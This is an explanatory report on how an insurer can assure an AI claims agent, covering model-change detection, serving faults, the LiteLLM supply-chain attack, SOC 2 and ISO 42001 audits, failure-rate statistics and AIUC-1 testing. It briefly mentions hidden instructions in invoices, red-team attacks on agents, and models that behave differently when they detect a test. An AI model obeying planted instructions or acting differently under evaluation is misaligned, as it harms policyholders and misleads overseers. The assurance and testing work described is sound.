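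Hourly checks of this kind cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint at one OpenAI model's prices, compared with $146 for Gao's test. However, they need the endpoint to return probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to many hosts, did so. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) avoids this requirement by using prompts on which even a tiny change to the model can dramatically alter the answer, at a thirtieth of the cost of other text-only methods. Neither method can identify what changed. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) notes that an endpoint can vary even when the host believes it is serving the same model. Still, an inexpensive way to detect changes lets the vendor know when to rerun the insurer's old claims.

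### Serving faults at Anthropic

A served model can perform worse than the tested one even when the provider has not substituted a different model. The best-documented case is in Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025), which describes three faults that had made its Claude models give worse answers since early August.

From 5 August, Anthropic's system mistakenly sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4, about 0.8% at first, to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread work across its servers increased the errors, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. The system tended to keep a user on the same server, so some people got a run of poor answers while others saw nothing wrong. A second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.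 A third, in the software that translates code for Google's AI chips, sometimes excluded the most likely next word from the model's options.

The effect depended on the host. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI, and the other two faults did not affect either host. Anthropic's own service had the most errors, although an auditor would naturally use it as the reference for a closed model.

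Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. An outside test would probably have missed the early stage too, when 0.8% of requests were misrouted, because a sample of 250 would have contained only about two of them. Anthropic said it never lowers quality because of demand, and promised more sensitive evaluations that run continuously on its live systems. A buyer has only Anthropic's word for most of this account, though few hosts have published anything as detailed about their own failures.

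### Moonshot's comparison of hosts

When many hosts offer the same open model weights, the developer can compare the hosts. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, began doing so after complaints that Kimi K2 worked less well at some hosts. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each host and examines the tool calls, the structured commands an agent uses to operate other software. A claims agent would use one to look up a policy or issue a payment.

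Moonshot measures whether a host's copy calls a tool on the same requests as its own service does, using a score that counts both missed and unwanted calls. Its own service averages only 76% against itself on Kimi K2 Thinking and 84% on Kimi K2 0905, because the models are partly random, so it accepts 73% and 80% from others. It also measures what share of the calls are in a valid format. These are some of the results from 15 November 2025:

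| Host | K2 Thinking: valid format | K2 Thinking: calls tools when it should | K2 0905: valid format | K2 0905: calls tools when it should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 100% | Reference | 100% | Reference |
| Fireworks | 100% | Acceptable | 100% | Acceptable |
| DeepInfra | 86.91% | Acceptable | 100% | Acceptable |
| NovitaAI | 96.46% | Too low (72.22%) | 100% | Acceptable |
| Chutes | 83.05% | Too low (68.10%) | 96.70% | Acceptable |
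| Together | 84.63% | Acceptable | 71.96% | Acceptable |

Chutes's copy of K2 Thinking made 3,657 tool calls, compared with 1,958 for Moonshot's. That difference would matter to an insurer whose agent can pay claims. The table also shows that a host's record with one model poorly predicts its record with another.

Moonshot also sells access to Kimi, so it has an interest in other hosts looking bad. It has published half of its test requests, which lets others check at least part of the result, and one such check found an innocent explanation for a very large gap. An engineer ran K2 0905 on vLLM, a free program that many hosts use to serve models, and got 218 successful tool calls, compared with 1,286 from Moonshot's service. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces most of the gap to how the program and the model's own template formatted the conversation. One fault left out the marker that shows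 where the model's reply should begin. Fixes raised the number of successful calls to about a thousand. Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools that were not offered in the request. Moonshot's service blocks these with an extra component that vLLM lacked, so downloading the right weights was not enough to reproduce Moonshot's service.

Moonshot has since replaced the verifier with a broader set of six checks. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, one is a long mathematics test meant to detect compression damage that short tests miss. A full run of the checks takes about 15 hours on two large servers, which a host could afford but the claims vendor probably couldn't.

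### A poisoned package

In March 2026, attackers tampered with LiteLLM, a free software package that lets an application use many companies' models through one interface. A vendor like the one selling the claims agent might well use LiteLLM, perhaps without knowing, because other packages include it.

*LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026), by the security firm Datadog, traces the attack back to 19 March, when the attackers released a malicious version of Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws, and describes how they used the credentials they stole at each stage to reach the next project. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says its developers believe the attackers got in through Trivy, which LiteLLM used in its release process. On 24 March the attackers uploaded two versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. The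 malware collected passwords, cloud keys and other credentials and sent them to a web address that resembled the project's own. In 1.82.7 it ran when an application used the infected part of the package, and in 1.82.8 it ran whenever Python started.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions and says they were quarantined 2 hours 32 minutes after upload. LiteLLM puts that time at about 40 minutes. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations were set to install the newest version. Companies that had locked their installations to an earlier version were safe, as were users of LiteLLM's official ready-made image, which fixes the versions of everything inside it.

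Comparing the model's answers would not have revealed this attack, because the malware was meant to steal credentials and could do so without changing the model's output. The danger to the insurer would have been that attackers could use keys stolen from the vendor to open policyholders' files.

### What pinning, signing and attestation prove

Pinning a version means requesting one specific version and refusing automatic updates. For example, OpenAI's name "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" refers to a single dated version, and Chauvin and colleagues saw no change in it between June and December 2025. The vendor still has only the host's promise that a pinned name refers to the same model, and pinning doesn't cover the serving software, where Anthropic's faults arose. Developers eventually retire old versions, so the vendor needs a contract that requires notice of retirement.

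Pinning is stronger for software packages, because the vendor can record a hash of each file. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file produces a different hash. PyPI recommends a "lock file" containing these hashes, so that the installer rejects anything that doesn't match. It also suggests a cooldown, such as refusing any package less than three days old. That is longer than the LiteLLM attack lasted. Security fixes need an exemption, because the cooldown would otherwise delay them too.

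A digital signature adds evidence of who released a file. The publisher signs the file's hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. This works for model weights as well as for software, and LiteLLM began signing its ready-made images after the attack. A valid signature proves that the file has not changed since the key holder signed it, but not that the file is safe, because an attacker who controls the key can sign malware. A signed model file also doesn't prove that the host used that file to answer a particular claim, and buyers of closed models never see the file.

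A bill of materials for AI lists a product's components, such as the base model and its version, the fine-tuning data, and the software packages and their licences. On 24 March, a vendor with an accurate list could have searched it for the two bad versions, including any that came in through another package. The list can't prevent an attack, however. It is also usually the vendor's own claim, and it becomes inaccurate if nobody updates it when the product changes.

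Hardware attestation comes closest to showing the insurer that the model being served is the one that was tested. The host runs the model inside a protected area of the chip, called a trusted execution environment. The chip computes hashes of the software and weights loaded there and signs them with a key that the host cannot copy. The insurer, or someone acting for it, compares the signed hashes with those of the model that the evaluators tested. If they match, the host cannot secretly swap or compress the model on that machine, and it gains nothing by recognising test questions. The insurer has to trust the chip's maker instead of the host.

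The slowdown appears modest. On a small Llama model handling 64 requests at once, Cai and colleagues measured a 3% loss of total speed and a 16% longer wait for the first word. Adoption is harder, because hosts have to offer attestation and buyers need trustworthy hashes to compare against. For a closed model, only the developer can supply those hashes. Attestation also wouldn't reveal a bug in the approved software, such as the one that dropped the most likely word, because it confirms only that the approved software is running.

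## What do ISO 42001 certificates and SOC 2 reports establish?

Hardware checks can confirm which software a host is running, but not whether the vendor is well run. For evidence of that, buyers mostly get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or a SOC 2 report. SOC 2 is more established, and large buyers increasingly use it to judge vendors' security, according to Underhill's *SOC 2 Compliance Is Reshaping Enterprise Procurement* (2026). ControlForge's practitioner guide, *SOC 2* (2026), notes that no regulator requires a report, but that young software companies find it hard to sell to big American customers without one. The guide lists claims administrators among the businesses that typically need a report.

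### How a vendor gets an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

ISO uses "management system" to mean the policies, roles, records and routines that a company uses to set goals and check whether it is meeting them. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, describes such a system for AI. The certification company DQS notes that the standard suits any organisation that provides, develops or uses AI. The model developer, the vendor and the insurer could therefore each hold a certificate, and each would cover different work.

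A company must follow all the main clauses of ISO 42001 to get a certificate, according to Davies's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*. The vendor of the claims agent would have to define which activities its AI management system covers, decide who is responsible for them, assess the risks, and consider how the agent could affect people such as policyholders. After that, it would have to audit itself at planned intervals, and its top managers would have to review the results.

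An annex adds 38 controls, such as recording where data came from, logging what an AI system does and deciding how to test it. The vendor can leave out controls that its risk assessment gives no reason to adopt. Its statement of applicability lists the controls it considers necessary and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. A vendor that has never trained a model might reasonably exclude a control on preparing training data. If it later fine-tunes a model on old claims, the exclusion is no longer justified, but a customer who has seen only the certificate can't tell.

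The certifier audits the vendor in two stages. In stage 1, its auditors read the vendor's documents and decide whether the vendor is ready for a full audit. In stage 2, they check whether staff do what the documents describe. If a procedure requires two people to approve any change to the agent's instructions, the auditors might pick several recent changes and look for both approvals. Sensiba's *What Is ISO/IEC 42001?* says the audit also covers security, ethical questions and how the vendor manages a system from conception to operation.

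A failing that casts doubt on the whole management system is a "major nonconformity", which the vendor must correct before it can be certified. For a minor nonconformity, the certifier can accept a plan to fix it. Someone at the certifier who took no part in the audit then decides whether to issue the certificate.

An ISO 42001 certificate lasts three years. The certifier returns at least once a year for a shorter surveillance audit, which samples only part of the management system, and does a fuller audit before renewing the certificate. At any point before then, it can suspend or withdraw the certificate or narrow its scope. A vendor can replace the model inside its agent several times during those three years and remain certified, as long as it follows its own procedure for such changes.

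### Who checks the certifiers

ISO writes standards but doesn't certify anyone. Certifiers of management systems follow a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, and ISO (2025) added requirements for AI in ISO/IEC 42006. The 42006 standard covers conflicts of interest, auditors' competence, audit length, surveillance and the contents of certificates. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025), the British edition, justifies specific rules on competence by noting that the certification market is new. An auditor who can inspect a factory's quality records may not know what to ask about a language model.

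In the final draft of the standard, ISO tied the length of an audit to the number of people who work on the company's AI systems, with adjustments for other factors. A vendor with thirty employees can therefore expect a fairly short audit, even if its agent handles claims for a hundred insurers.

Accreditation bodies such as UKAS, or ANAB in the United States, inspect a certifier's files and watch its auditors work. According to ISO, they can use ISO/IEC 42006 as their criteria. But a certifier can generally operate without accreditation and still issue certificates that name ISO 42001. An accredited certifier may also be accredited only for other standards, such as the one for information security.

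ISO/IEC 42006 came out about 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001, so certifiers issued the earliest AI certificates before it existed. New certifiers are still joining the market. In July, CPA Practice Advisor's *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (2026) reported that the accounting firm Aprio had gained accreditation.

### How an accountant produces a SOC 2 report

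A SOC 2 report gives an accountant's opinion and much of the evidence behind it, but no certificate or pass mark. It follows rules set by the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants. The firms that issue these reports are licensed by state boards and reviewed by other accounting firms, rather than accredited.

The vendor first writes a system description, which covers the service, the people, software and data involved, the vendor's main commitments to customers, and its controls. The vendor must also disclose serious incidents that resulted from failed controls or kept it from meeting those commitments. Its managers sign a statement that the description is fair and that the controls are suitable.

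The auditor judges the controls against the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria. Open Security Architecture's *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* counts 61 criteria in five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Nearly every report covers security, which has 33 criteria, and the vendor chooses whether to add the other categories. The criteria are broad. Under one of them, for example, the company should authorise and test changes to its software, but it decides how.

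Under each criterion, the AICPA lists "points of focus", which are suggestions of what to consider. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that a vendor's controls need not address every point. The vendor and its auditor decide whether the controls meet the criterion as a whole.

A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three months to a year. Suppose the vendor has a rule to cancel people's logins within a day of their leaving. For a Type I report dated 30 June, the auditor would check that the rule exists and that the vendor has a workable way of applying it. For a Type II report covering January to June, the auditor would also take a list of people who left in those months and check when their logins stopped working. The insurer should prefer Type II, since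 a vendor can write a good rule the week before the auditor arrives.

Auditors usually test a sample. Suppose the vendor changed the agent's software 1,000 times in a year, and the auditor picks 25 of the changes at random to check whether someone approved them. If 100 of the 1,000 lacked approval, the chance that all 25 were approved is only about 7%. If 20 lacked approval, it is about 60%. So a clean sample is good evidence that the vendor doesn't routinely skip approval, but weak evidence that it never does, and a single unapproved change could make the agent misread an exclusion.

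When a control didn't work as described, the auditor reports an exception, such as 2 of the 25 changes having no approval. The auditor may still decide that the vendor met the criterion because another control, such as an automatic daily check for unapproved changes, covered the same risk. A report can therefore contain exceptions and still have a clean, or "unqualified", opinion. A qualified opinion means the auditor is satisfied except for a particular problem. An adverse opinion means the problems are serious and widespread, and a disclaimer means the auditor couldn't get enough evidence to form an opinion.

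A SOC 2 report states who may rely on it, typically the vendor's customers, prospective customers, business partners and regulators who understand the service. Readers unfamiliar with the service might misread the report. For example, they might not realise that some controls work only if customers also take certain steps. Vendors usually ask readers to sign a confidentiality agreement because the report describes the vendor's defences in some detail.

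A SOC 3 report uses the same criteria as a SOC 2 report but is for general use, as Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* explains, so a vendor can post it on its website. It gives the auditor's opinion without the list of tests and results, so it is a poor substitute for the full SOC 2 report if the insurer can get one. The same magazine describes SOC 1 reports, which cover controls that affect customers' financial reporting. The insurer's accountants may want a SOC 1 report as well, because the agent pays claims.

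### Two vendors with clean reports

Suppose the insurer has narrowed its choice to two vendors. Each has a Type II report for the same year, with an unqualified opinion and no exceptions. Vendor A chose to include security, confidentiality and processing integrity, while Vendor B chose only security. The table shows what their auditors tested.

| Subject | Vendor A's auditor tested | Vendor B's auditor tested |
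|---|---|---|
| Access to the agent's code and data | Quarterly review of who has access | Quarterly review of who has access |
| Staff rules on AI | Yearly signature of the AI policy | Yearly signature of the AI policy |
| Change of model | Two approvals, after a rerun of 300 sample claims | Nothing |
| Records of what the agent does | Log of every decision and payment, with a weekly review | Log of staff logins only |
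| Hidden instructions in documents | Staff review of every document that a filter flags | Nothing |

Neither vendor has broken any rule. Baker Tilly suggests several AI controls that fit the existing criteria, including logging model behavior and tracking every version. Vendor A adopted controls of this kind. Vendor B treated its agent like any other software and persuaded its auditor that its general controls were enough. The two opinions could be worded almost identically, apart from the category names.

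The vendors are also judged on different commitments. The auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls provide reasonable assurance that the vendor kept its own commitments to customers, based on the criteria the vendor chose. Vendor B may have promised little beyond keeping data secure. If a vendor promises more, its auditor has more to test and the vendor has more ways to fail.

Danielle Supkis Cheek of the audit-software company Caseware told the Journal of Accountancy that a vendor needs to work out which AI risks it is trying to guard against before an examination, because this helps determine the criteria. She called this "scope negotiation". Customers seldom take part in it. Scope can also vary under ISO/IEC 42001, since two certified vendors can have different statements of applicability. One framework also can't substitute for another. Control Institute's *Audit Criteria* makes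 this point about SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001, a security standard that many vendors are also certified to.

### What a clean report leaves open

Vendor A's report is more useful, but it doesn't show that the vendor's agent makes good decisions. The auditor confirmed that the vendor reran 300 sample claims before each change of model and that two people approved the results. If those people accepted an agent that agreed with experienced adjusters on 85% of the claims, the auditor had no particular reason to object. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't set a minimum score either.

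Baker Tilly summarises the processing integrity category as requiring systems to process data accurately, completely, on time and with proper authorisation. This may not fill the gap, because accuracy here depends on what the vendor has undertaken to do. If Vendor A promises only to draft decisions for an adjuster to review, a wrong draft may not count as a processing error. An auditor can also learn less from a few examples of a model's work than from a few examples of ordinary software's. Software that calculates one deductible correctly will usually calculate the next one correctly too, but a model that handles burst pipes well may still be bad at subsidence.

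Resistance to misuse has to be tested separately. An auditor can check that Vendor A's filter for hidden instructions was switched on all year and that staff reviewed whatever it flagged, but finding out how many hidden instructions get past the filter requires attacking the agent. Vendors often give their SOC 2 auditor the results of a penetration test, in which hired testers try to break into the company's systems. These testers may have tested only the network and the login page and never tried to manipulate the model.

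Both documents are even weaker evidence about the safety of the underlying model. A vendor's SOC 2 report usually excludes its suppliers, and its ISO certificate covers only its own management system. If the model's developer has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the insurer can infer that the developer has a process for assessing risks and that a certifier has examined it. But the developer decides which risks are acceptable, so it could follow its process and still release a model that an outside safety researcher would consider dangerous.

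The accounting profession acknowledges some of these limits. Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance* describes a joint report by the AICPA and its Canadian counterpart, which says accountants lack suitable criteria for qualities such as fairness and explainability. Without agreed criteria, two readers can take the same conclusion to mean different things. The report also warns that evidence about an AI system loses relevance as the system changes. A Type II report for 2026 might reach the insurer in February 2027. If the vendor switched models in January, all the control tests in that report would predate the switch.

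### The AICPA's proposed changes

The AICPA has proposed new SOC 2 criteria that deal with AI directly. It released the draft in late October 2026 and is taking comments until 15 January 2027. Umesh (2026) reports in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* that the draft would merge overlapping criteria, drop some and add others. New points of focus would cover AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning (tampering with data to corrupt a model), training data management, disclosure of AI-generated output and the risks of automated decisions.

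This would make it harder for a company like Vendor B to ignore prompt manipulation. Its auditor or a customer could point to a published list that mentions the problem and ask why an agent that reads invoices from strangers has no control for it.

Still, the AI topics that Umesh describes are points of focus, and under current guidance a company doesn't have to address every one. Vendor B could argue that it doesn't need a control on training data because it doesn't train models, which is reasonable, or that its general security controls already deal with prompt manipulation, which is doubtful. Its auditor would have to decide whether to accept either argument. The previous revision, in 2022, updated the points of focus but not the criteria (EY, 2022). The new draft goes further, and KPMG expects it to produce criteria designed specifically for SOC 2 and SOC 3 work. But a point of focus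 on monitoring models covers whether the vendor tracks its model's performance, without setting a standard for how well the model must perform.

If the AICPA approves the draft, the new criteria will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, so many buyers won't see a report based on them until well into 2028. Companies can adopt them earlier, and an insurer negotiating a contract in 2027 could reasonably ask its vendor to do so.

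In November, CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026) reported that the AICPA also wants to revise the rules for system descriptions. An auditor generally tests only what the description covers, so requiring vendors to describe their use of AI clearly could help an insurer more than adding several points of focus.

The AICPA is also revising its general standards for this type of examination. Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* says auditors may check more closely whether the evidence they receive is complete and reliable, though the final rules could differ. Separately, the AICPA is piloting a certification for AI systems and agents. According to the Journal of Accountancy, a full launch is expected in early 2027.

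### The case for asking for them anyway

The documents are still useful. A company with thirty employees often relies on memory and goodwill. To get through a stage 2 audit or a Type II examination, it has to write down who may change the agent, keep dated records of each change, and fix problems that the auditor finds. Some of this is paperwork for its own sake. But if the agent wrongly refuses forty water-damage claims in May, the vendor can use those records to find out which version was running, who approved it and which other policyholders may have been affected, where it might otherwise have to guess.

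Unlike a salesperson's assurance that "we take security very seriously," these documents also make someone at the vendor accountable. For a SOC 2 report, the vendor's managers have to sign a statement about their controls, and ISO/IEC 42001 requires senior management to assign responsibility for AI.

Ordinary security failures are also a large part of the risk in an AI product. The attackers who tampered with the LiteLLM package in March were after passwords and cloud keys, and SOC 2 auditors have tested the kinds of controls that limit such damage for years. A SOC 2 report doesn't measure the model's accuracy, but it gives an insurer useful evidence about the risk of a security breach, which could expose every policyholder's file.

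Another argument is that one examination can serve all of a vendor's customers, which lowers costs. The Journal of Accountancy adds that accountants need a licence and must follow professional standards and include people with the right expertise on the team. The magazine isn't neutral, because the AICPA publishes it, but these obligations are real, and many consultants who offer "AI audits" don't have them.

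Like model cards, these certificates and reports are probably most useful for ruling out vendors. A vendor that has sold to large companies for years and still can't produce a SOC 2 Type II report should have a good explanation. A clean report is weaker evidence than a missing one, because a careless company can get one by limiting what the audit covers.

### Do certified firms have fewer incidents?

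There is little evidence on whether companies certified to ISO/IEC 42001 have fewer failures, because the standard is too new. Studies of two older schemes reached opposite results.

*Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) examines OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety management standard. As with ISO/IEC 42001, outside certifiers check a company's management system, not its results. The study matched certifiers' records with US government data on injuries and found that certificates did indicate safer workplaces. Workplaces that sought certification already tended to be safer, and certification then reduced injuries and illnesses by about 20%.

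Benjamin Edelman found the reverse for website privacy seals in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009). In data from automated safety tests of a large number of sites, those with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as those without one. The seal was easy to get and dubious sites had the most to gain from it, which made TRUSTe an example of Akerlof's unreliable school.

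AI certificates could turn out like either the TRUSTe seal or the workplace safety certificates. ISO/IEC 42001 involves much more checking than the TRUSTe seal did, which is a reason to expect a result closer to the workplace one. However, a workplace safety certificate covers the site where the injuries happen, while an AI vendor's worst failures may begin with a model that another company trained. American employers are also legally required to record injuries, whereas nobody keeps a comparable count of claims that an AI agent wrongly refused.

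Any study of SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 42001 would also have to account for better-run companies noticing more of their own failures. Suppose a certified vendor has six security incidents in a year and detects five, while an uncertified one has ten and detects three. A researcher who counted reported incidents would conclude that the certified vendor was worse. Company size further complicates the comparison, because larger companies are more likely to have a SOC 2 report and they also attract more attackers.

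A convincing study would follow the same companies before and after certification, compare them with similar companies that got certified later, and count incidents using a source the companies don't control. Breach notices that companies must file by law might supply the count of security incidents. Insurers are probably the best source on bad claims decisions, because they know how many of the agent's refusals they had to reverse after policyholders complained.

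## What do tests and certificates of the product itself add?

A SOC 2 auditor can confirm that a vendor reran 300 sample claims before it changed models, but only a test of the finished agent can show the insurer how often the agent gets a claim wrong. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which owns a certification standard for AI agents, made a similar point in its July 2026 *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC argued that an assessment should cover an agent's instructions, tools, permissions and human checks, because tests of the underlying model alone cannot show whether a bank or insurer has adequate controls on the product it uses.

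### How to test the claims agent

A tester starts by choosing which failures to look for. The claims agent might refuse a valid claim, pay the wrong person, reveal another policyholder's details or follow an instruction hidden in a repair invoice. The tester should count each kind separately, because ten failures in 1,000 claims is not a good result if all ten are payments to fraudsters.

The tester next collects test cases. Old claims are the best source for ordinary decisions, but experienced adjusters should decide them again, since the original decisions may have been wrong. Old claims include few rare events and no attacks aimed at an AI agent, so the tester has to write those cases or have a model generate them. A model can produce 500 versions of a burst-pipe claim in minutes, but if they are near-copies, the agent may pass or fail them all together. The Australian government's *Statement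 28* requires agencies to try incorrect and harmful inputs, deliberately cause faults, and test reliability under extreme conditions. It recommends but does not require adversarial testing, in which testers try to break the system's security and privacy protections.

The tester then runs the agent as the insurer will use it, with the same model version, instructions, filters and file access, but with a dummy payments system. The tester has to check what the agent does as well as what it writes, because an agent can write a correct letter and pay the wrong amount.

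Someone has to grade the results. People can grade a few hundred decisions carefully, but for thousands the tester will probably use another AI model, which makes its own mistakes. Suppose the agent gets 20 of 1,000 claims wrong. A grading model that catches 90% of wrong decisions and mistakenly flags 3% of right ones will flag 18 of the 20 wrong decisions and about 29 of the 980 right ones. That makes 47 flags, so the agent's failure rate looks like 4.7% when it is really 2%. If people regrade a sample of the same decisions, the tester can estimate the grading model's error rates and correct for them:

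true failure rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

The corrected failure rate here is (0.047 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03), or about 0.02. An insurer can't make this correction if it gets the failure rate without the grader's error rates.

Finally, the test needs a pass mark for each kind of failure, preferably one the insurer and vendor agree on before seeing any results. The mark should allow for chance. If an agent wrongly refuses 4 of 200 sample claims, the best estimate of its failure rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 4.5%. An insurer that can tolerate at most 3% needs to test more claims before it can conclude that the agent is good enough.

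### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose the agent makes no mistakes of a particular kind in n trials. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability exactly 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate were above the bound, the agent would have less than a 5% chance of a clean test. The bound is close to 3/n for all but very small tests, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The table applies the bound to an agent that handles a million claims a year.

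| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 29,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

So 1,000 clean trials can't rule out about 3,000 failures a year. The agent may do far better, or never fail at all, but the test is too small to show it. One failure in the 1,000 trials raises the bound to about 0.47%, or 4,700 claims a year. A grader who misses half of all failures also raises the bound, to about 0.6% after 1,000 apparently clean trials.

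This matters more when no person checks the decision. Nobody reviews the small claims that the agent pays by itself, so the buyer needs either a larger test for wrong payments or a low limit on each payment.

The formula also assumes independent trials. A tester who runs 100 claims ten times each can report 1,000 trials, but if the agent always gives the same answer to the same claim, the test has only 100 independent results and the bound is about 3%. The repeat runs still show whether the agent is consistent.

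### When real claims differ from the test

The bound applies only to claims like those in the test. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 test claims involve subsidence, where the ground sinks under a house, and the agent gets all 20 right. Those 20 results give an upper bound of about 14% on the failure rate for subsidence claims. That may not matter while subsidence makes up 2% of claims, but if a dry summer raises its share to 30%, the insurer has 300,000 such claims in a year, and the test can't rule out about 42,000 failures among them.

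Attackers cause a bigger problem, because they look for claims that make the agent fail. If one unusual wording in 100,000 makes the agent pay a false claim, a random test of 1,000 claims will almost certainly miss it. A fraudster who finds that wording can use it every time and share it with others. An attacker who doesn't know where the agent is weak can still keep trying. A test with 1,000 clean trials can't rule out a 0.3% chance of success per attempt, and at that rate someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

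Testers therefore need to attack the agent as a determined fraudster would, adapting each attempt to the agent's last answer. The result is harder to express as a failure rate. If two skilled testers spend a week and find no way to make the agent pay, that is informative, but nobody can turn it into a number of failures a year, and a third tester might succeed on the first afternoon. Limits on what the agent can do, such as a cap on payments to any one bank account, help even against attacks that no tester thought of.

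The bound also expires when the vendor changes the product. In its submission, AIUC lists changes that should lead a financial firm to reassess an agent, including a new model version, different instructions, wider permissions and a new type of customer. It recommends repeating only the affected tests if the firm can show that the rest of the system is unaffected. That is cheaper than starting again, though it may be hard to show for a new model, which could affect every decision the agent makes. (Some models can also tell when they are being tested, so even an unchanged agent may behave differently in use.)

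### AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents

AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, requires regular testing of this kind. The July 2026 release has 51 requirements: 8 on data and privacy, 10 on security, 12 on safety, 4 on reliability, 15 on accountability and 2 on risks to society. AIUC revises the standard every quarter.

Most of the requirements are for a safeguard, a policy or a plan. For example, the vendor should limit the data its agent can reach, cap the transactions it can make and plan for what to do when it harms a customer. Under six of the requirements, outside testers must examine the agent at least once a quarter. They must attack it, including with planted instructions, and check for harmful output, answers outside its job, invented facts, misuse of its tools and any other high-risk outputs that the vendor has listed in its own classification of risks.

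This last requirement could be valuable to the insurer because none of the 51 deals specifically with whether an agent applies an insurance policy correctly. A test for invented facts might catch the agent citing a nonexistent exclusion, but it could miss the agent misapplying a real one. If the insurer persuades the vendor to add wrongful refusals to its list of risks, outside testers will have to look for them every quarter.

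AIUC gives a hypothetical example, similar to the claims agent, of an agent that tries to make an unauthorised refund. The vendor supplies the agent's transaction limits, a log of its actions and the settings that restrict its tools. A tester then tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data and make decisions outside its job. The report records what counted as a pass, what failed, what the vendor fixed and how the retest went. The financial firm then decides whether it can accept the remaining risk.

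Some safeguards that an insurer might take for granted are optional under AIUC-1, including flagging high-risk outputs for human review and letting users stop or redirect the agent. Human approval before a sensitive action is a supplementary control. A certified agent could therefore pay claims that nobody has reviewed, within whatever limits the vendor has set.

AIUC-1 also relies mainly on the model developer's own test results for its two requirements on risks to society, which cover cyberattacks and weapons capable of mass harm. A certificate for the claims agent therefore adds little to what the developer has already reported about those dangers.

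Under another requirement, vendors are supposed to limit what they publish about their systems so that they don't help attackers. Performance figures are one of the examples given, so the insurer may have to sign a confidentiality agreement to see the numbers it most needs.

### Who tests and who holds AIUC-1 certificates

AIUC accredits outside firms to audit the vendor's safeguards, but runs the technical tests and issues the certificates itself. Schellman (2026) announced in February that it had become the first of these auditors. Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation, lists Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as others. BSI also offers the audit of operational controls (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). According to Sensiba, the auditor has to review the agent's production code, configuration and logs, which should reveal more than the vendor's policies.

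Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* notes that no external accreditation body oversees AIUC-1, unlike certification to ISO/IEC 42001. AIUC also sells insurance for the agents it certifies. The vendor chooses which agent to submit, and with which tools and data. Zeltser recommends that buyers find out exactly what the audit covered and ask for evidence from the latest quarterly test, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

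Having one company run all the tests makes results easier to compare, but every certificate then shares the same blind spots. If AIUC's attacks miss a technique, every certified agent could be vulnerable to it. AIUC warned the Financial Stability Board that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods could create "correlated false confidence", and that applies to its own scheme. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC also works with the vendor to fix any gaps before testing the agent. This probably makes agents safer, but they may then do better on AIUC's attacks than on anyone else's.

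Several well-known companies hold the certificate. In May, Bramwell (2026) reported in *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* that Fieldguide had obtained one for its auditing agents, with Schellman as auditor. In August, KPMG (2026) announced one for aIQ Capture, an agent product it built, and named Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable among the other holders. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) says companies in its public registry have been able to display the certificate there since June. An insurer can therefore look up at least some vendors without asking them.

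KPMG's product went through more than 900 tests, including tests for invented facts, planted instructions and unsafe content. The announcement doesn't give the number it passed. If it passed all 900, and they were a fair sample of real use, the upper bound on its overall failure rate would be about 0.33%. The bound for any single kind of failure would be higher, at about 1.7% if there were five kinds with 180 tests each. Many of the tests were attacks, though, so they are not a sample of ordinary use, and a good result may be more impressive than these figures suggest. A buyer can't work out an upper bound on the failure rate from the certificate alone, because AIUC-1 requires testing and fixing problems but doesn't set a maximum failure rate.

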